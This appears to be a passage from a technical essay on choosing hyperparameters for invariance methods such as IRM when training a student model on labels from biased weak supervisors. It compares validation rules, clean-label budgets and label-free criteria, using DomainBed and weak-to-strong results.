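- *Training-domain validation* sets aside part of the data from each training environment and picks the model that is most accurate on all these parts together. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
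- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* omits each training environment in turn, trains on the rest and measures accuracy on the omitted one. It then retrains on all of them with the settings that had the best average. This assumes that the training and test environments are draws from one larger population of environments.
- *Test-domain validation*, or the *oracle*, picks the model that is most accurate on labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm 20 looks at these data, one per random choice of settings, and no early stopping. They don't consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, because it uses labels that a developer wouldn't have.

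The choice of rule changed the ranking of the methods on Colored MNIST, where colour is the shortcut. These accuracies are averages over the environments held out in turn, so they aren't comparable with those from the original IRM experiment.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
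| Group DRO | 52.0% | 32.2% | 61.2% |

The three methods are tied with training-domain validation, but IRM leads pooled training by nearly 12 points with the oracle. IRM could therefore find a much better model, but selecting by accuracy on the training environments passed it over because a model that follows colour scores higher there. Leaving one environment out has a further drawback on this dataset because only two environments are available for training. Each trial model learns from just one, so an invariance penalty has no second environment to compare it with.

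Validating on omitted environments selected worse models than ordinary validation on several DomainBed datasets, even though it seems closer to the real problem. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a more careful version with ordinary training. For each task, he trained an image classifier with 64 different settings and kept the 16 that did best in training-domain validation. He then chose among these by their average accuracy on omitted environments minus the standard deviation across those environments, which favoured consistency. He designed this rule on two datasets, then fixed it before testing it on two others.

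On the new datasets, the rule gained 0.10 percentage points over training-domain validation, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better on 5 of the 14 hidden environments and worse on 9, with differences ranging from a 4.3-point loss to a 2.7-point gain. By design, the rule's choice always had at least as good a leave-one-out score, so a better score on the available environments didn't reliably mean better performance on a new one.

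### The same rules applied to supervisors

For a panel of supervisors, training-domain validation checks the student against the same supervisors' labels on new items. This estimates the mismatch in the first table, which is what pooled training minimizes. Selecting models this way will therefore lead to little or no penalty unless the penalty reduces memorization.

Validating on a held-out supervisor should expose a student that copied the individual faults of the others, but it can miss faults that all the supervisors share. Suppose a developer trains on supervisors with scores $a+0.5b+c$ and $a+1.5b+c$, where $c$ is a confident tone, and validates on a third whose score is $a+b+c$. The correct score is $a$, but a student that learned $a+b+c$ would match the third supervisor's labels exactly.

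| Student | Mismatch with the third supervisor | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, $a+b+c$ | 0 | 2 |
| IRM, $a+c$ | 1 | 1 |

The pooled student matches the third supervisor perfectly, so validation selects it over the IRM student, even though its true error is twice as large. The third supervisor has the same bias toward longer answers as the others, so the IRM student scores lower because it dropped that bias. The supervisors' shared bias toward confident answers doesn't affect the comparison, since both students have it in full.

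Taking turns with the omitted supervisor doesn't solve this. Suppose $m$ supervisors differ only in their length biases, which have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average mismatch on the omitted supervisor is

$$\text{pooled: }\Big(\frac{m}{m-1}\Big)^2\sigma^2,\qquad \text{IRM: }\mu^2+\sigma^2$$

For the three supervisors above, these are 0.38 and 1.17. The rule chooses IRM only if $\mu^2<\sigma^2(2m-1)/(m-1)^2$. With ten supervisors, the average bias must be less than about half the standard deviation of the biases. In such a panel, some supervisors usually favour short answers and others long ones, so pooling already cancels much of the bias. The rule rejects IRM when nearly all supervisors favour long answers, which is when IRM would help most.

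In the two-supervisor example, the validating supervisor leads to the right choice only if its length bias is below 0.5, which makes it less biased than either training supervisor. A developer who knew this could train directly on that supervisor's labels and lose little.

The oracle corresponds to checking students against clean labels on the real task. It picks IRM when the correct score is $a$ and pooled training when it is $a+b+c$. None of the other rules can change their choice based on which score is correct.

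### What clean labels are worth

Burns and colleagues measured how much clean labels help in choosing one setting, the stopping time. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels, so the weak labels provided only about a third of the gain.

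Burns and colleagues call this use of true labels cheating, not a valid method. They also note that the best test accuracy during training may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance. When nobody can check a method's settings, it is valuable for the method to depend less on them. Their loss term that rewards confidence made the stopping time less important. With a large gap between supervisor and student, it reduced the advantage of using true rather than weak labels to decide when to stop from about 15 points to 5.

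In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how much weakly supervised methods depend on clean validation labels. They tested five methods, none of them IRM, V-REx or group DRO, on eight English-language datasets whose weak labels mostly came from simple rules such as keyword matching. Every method outperformed the weak labels it trained on when its settings were chosen using clean validation labels. When weak validation labels were used instead, the methods barely outperformed their training labels and did no better than with random settings.

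The benefit of using clean labels to choose settings usually levelled off at about 30 labels per class, or 200 sentences for tasks that involve marking names in text. But Zhu and colleagues found that the same labels were usually more useful for training. On most of the classification tasks, a model trained only on 10 to 20 clean examples per class matched or beat COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, which used those examples to choose its settings. With fewer than five per class, COSINE did better.

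Complex methods also lost most of their advantage once every model was trained further on the clean labels. Ordinary training on the weak labels then did about as well. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences), adding the weak labels improved the result by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Clean labels helped most when a fair share of them contradicted the weak ones, and substantially less when more than 70% agreed. This suggests spending part of a labelling budget on items where the supervisors are probably wrong.

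These datasets are easier than the problems weak supervision is meant for. A person can label a film review correctly in a few seconds, and keyword rules make cruder mistakes than a language model does. Clean labels for difficult problems may be far more expensive, and training on a handful of them might not improve a student much. Still, any test of an invariance method that uses clean labels to choose $\lambda$ should include a student trained on those labels for comparison.

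### Criteria that need no clean labels

Several label-free criteria could take the place of clean labels, but each one measures something other than accuracy.

*Agreement* with the supervisors favours a student that copies their shared mistakes, such as a consensus simulator, but it can still reveal a collapse. If the student suddenly agrees with no supervisor more often than chance, the penalty is probably too strong. Choosing the strongest penalty that avoids a collapse would work well in the first table if length is irrelevant, but it fails with the supervisors $a+c$ and $0.5a+c$. There, a strong penalty leads to the student $c$, which ignores correctness. Its outputs vary somewhat less than the pooled student's but still correlate strongly with both supervisors' scores, so the developer would get no obvious warning.

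Confidence has a similar weakness. According to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), label-free methods often assume that a heuristic, such as the entropy of a model's predictions, correlates with accuracy. A student trained on weak labels tends to be most confident where the supervisors agree, including where they are all wrong. Low confidence doesn't prove that the answers are bad either, since a strong IRMv1 penalty can lower a truthful student's confidence without changing its answers.

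*Calibration across environments* comes closer to IRM's goal. Wald and colleagues propose measuring the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy in each environment, then choosing a model for which this gap is small on average. The choice must also consider accuracy, because a model that always predicts the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. They prove that, in their setting, a linear classifier calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features generally uses none of those features.

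Unequal competence among supervisors distorts this score, as it does the IRMv1 penalty. If one supervisor is right 90% of the time and another 70%, a truthful student that is 80% confident has a gap of 10 points on each supervisor's labels. A student that learned a bias the supervisors share could have no gap. Requiring good accuracy on the supervisors' labels wouldn't exclude the second student, because it fits those labels well.

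*Worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, can expose a student that nearly always answers "no", but here the supervisors' labels define the classes. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the supervisors accept every correct answer and the same 20% of the incorrect ones. A truthful student then matches all of their "no" labels but only 83% of their "yes" labels, so its worst-class accuracy is 83%, while a student that copies the supervisors scores 100%.

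Other methods use unlabelled data from the new setting. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that approximate physical simulations, relies partly on importance-weighted validation. This method gives more weight to validation examples whose inputs resemble the new ones and assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) instead assumes that the class proportions have changed, and chooses the model with the highest predicted accuracy on a given batch of unlabelled data. Both approaches treat their labelled data as correct, so if the labels come from weak supervisors, the resulting score estimates how well a student would match those supervisors on the new inputs.

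### Tasks with known answers

A developer could also choose the settings on a different task where the answers are known, using the same supervisors and student. This is probably the best substitute for clean labels, because it can reveal errors that every supervisor makes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention such a proposal from the risk extrapolation paper and note that it depends on how closely the datasets are related.

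The supervisors' biases and the correct way to treat them need to be similar on both tasks. Suppose the known task is short arithmetic, where length is irrelevant, and the real task is writing safety reports, where thoroughness matters. In the first table, the developer would choose $\lambda=100$ on the arithmetic and get an error of 0.72 on the reports, compared with 0.04 for pooled training. The difficulty of the tasks also matters, because supervisors may accept persuasive mistakes only when they can't check the work.

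It helps to choose settings using many tasks with known labels and to keep some of those tasks in reserve. Burns and colleagues compared their student models with the true labels many times while developing their methods, but set aside about half of the language tasks and their largest model until later. Zaveri's separate datasets served the same purpose. Without them, a rule that did well on the data he used to design it might have looked like a general improvement. A setting that fails on the reserved tasks will probably fail on the real task too, though success on them can't show that it will work there.

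### How many clean labels are enough

Comparing two very different students takes few clean labels. In the example with a third supervisor, the pooled student's squared error exceeds the IRM student's by 1 on average. If the features are independent and normally distributed, this difference has a standard deviation of about 2.4 across items. With 25 clean labels, the average difference is therefore about two standard errors above zero.

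Detecting small differences in accuracy takes many more clean labels. Suppose two students disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and one of them is right on 60% of those. Their accuracies differ by 2 percentage points, and a random sample would need about 1,000 clean labels to put that difference two standard errors above zero. Labelling only the disagreements would take about 100 labels to do the same, because the questions they agree on don't show which student is more accurate. *Active model selection*, the subject of *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, is similarly meant to save labels by choosing which items to label.

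Trying many settings raises the number of clean labels needed, though perhaps not by much. Li and Cai simulated the related problem of deciding whether each of several students would beat the weak labels it trained on. Getting every decision right with 90% probability required 175 clean labels for 2 unrelated students and 749 for 256, but only 100 to 110 for any number of identical students. Neighbouring values of $\lambda$ produce similar students, so a fine search over one setting should be closer to the identical case. The numbers depend on the noise and on how close the decisions are.

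The labels used to choose a model shouldn't also be the only evidence of how good it is. If 20 student models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 87% on 100 shared test questions. Testing the chosen model on a second set of clean labels avoids this overestimate.

For an ordinary classification task, a few hundred clean labels would probably be enough to choose among a modest number of settings and detect large failures. Detecting a rare error that the weak supervisors share would take a larger or more targeted sample. A developer who has clean labels should also try training on some of them.

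Some tasks are too hard for anyone available to label cleanly, and more labels from the same kind of expert don't help if the experts share the supervisors' blind spots. The developer can then choose the penalty setting on tasks with known answers, train on the real task, and compare the resulting student with one trained on the pooled labels. The penalty has changed the answer on items where the two students disagree, so those are the best items to check if expert time becomes available. If the known tasks don't resemble the real one, the developer has little basis for a strong penalty, and pooled training with equal weights is the more defensible default.
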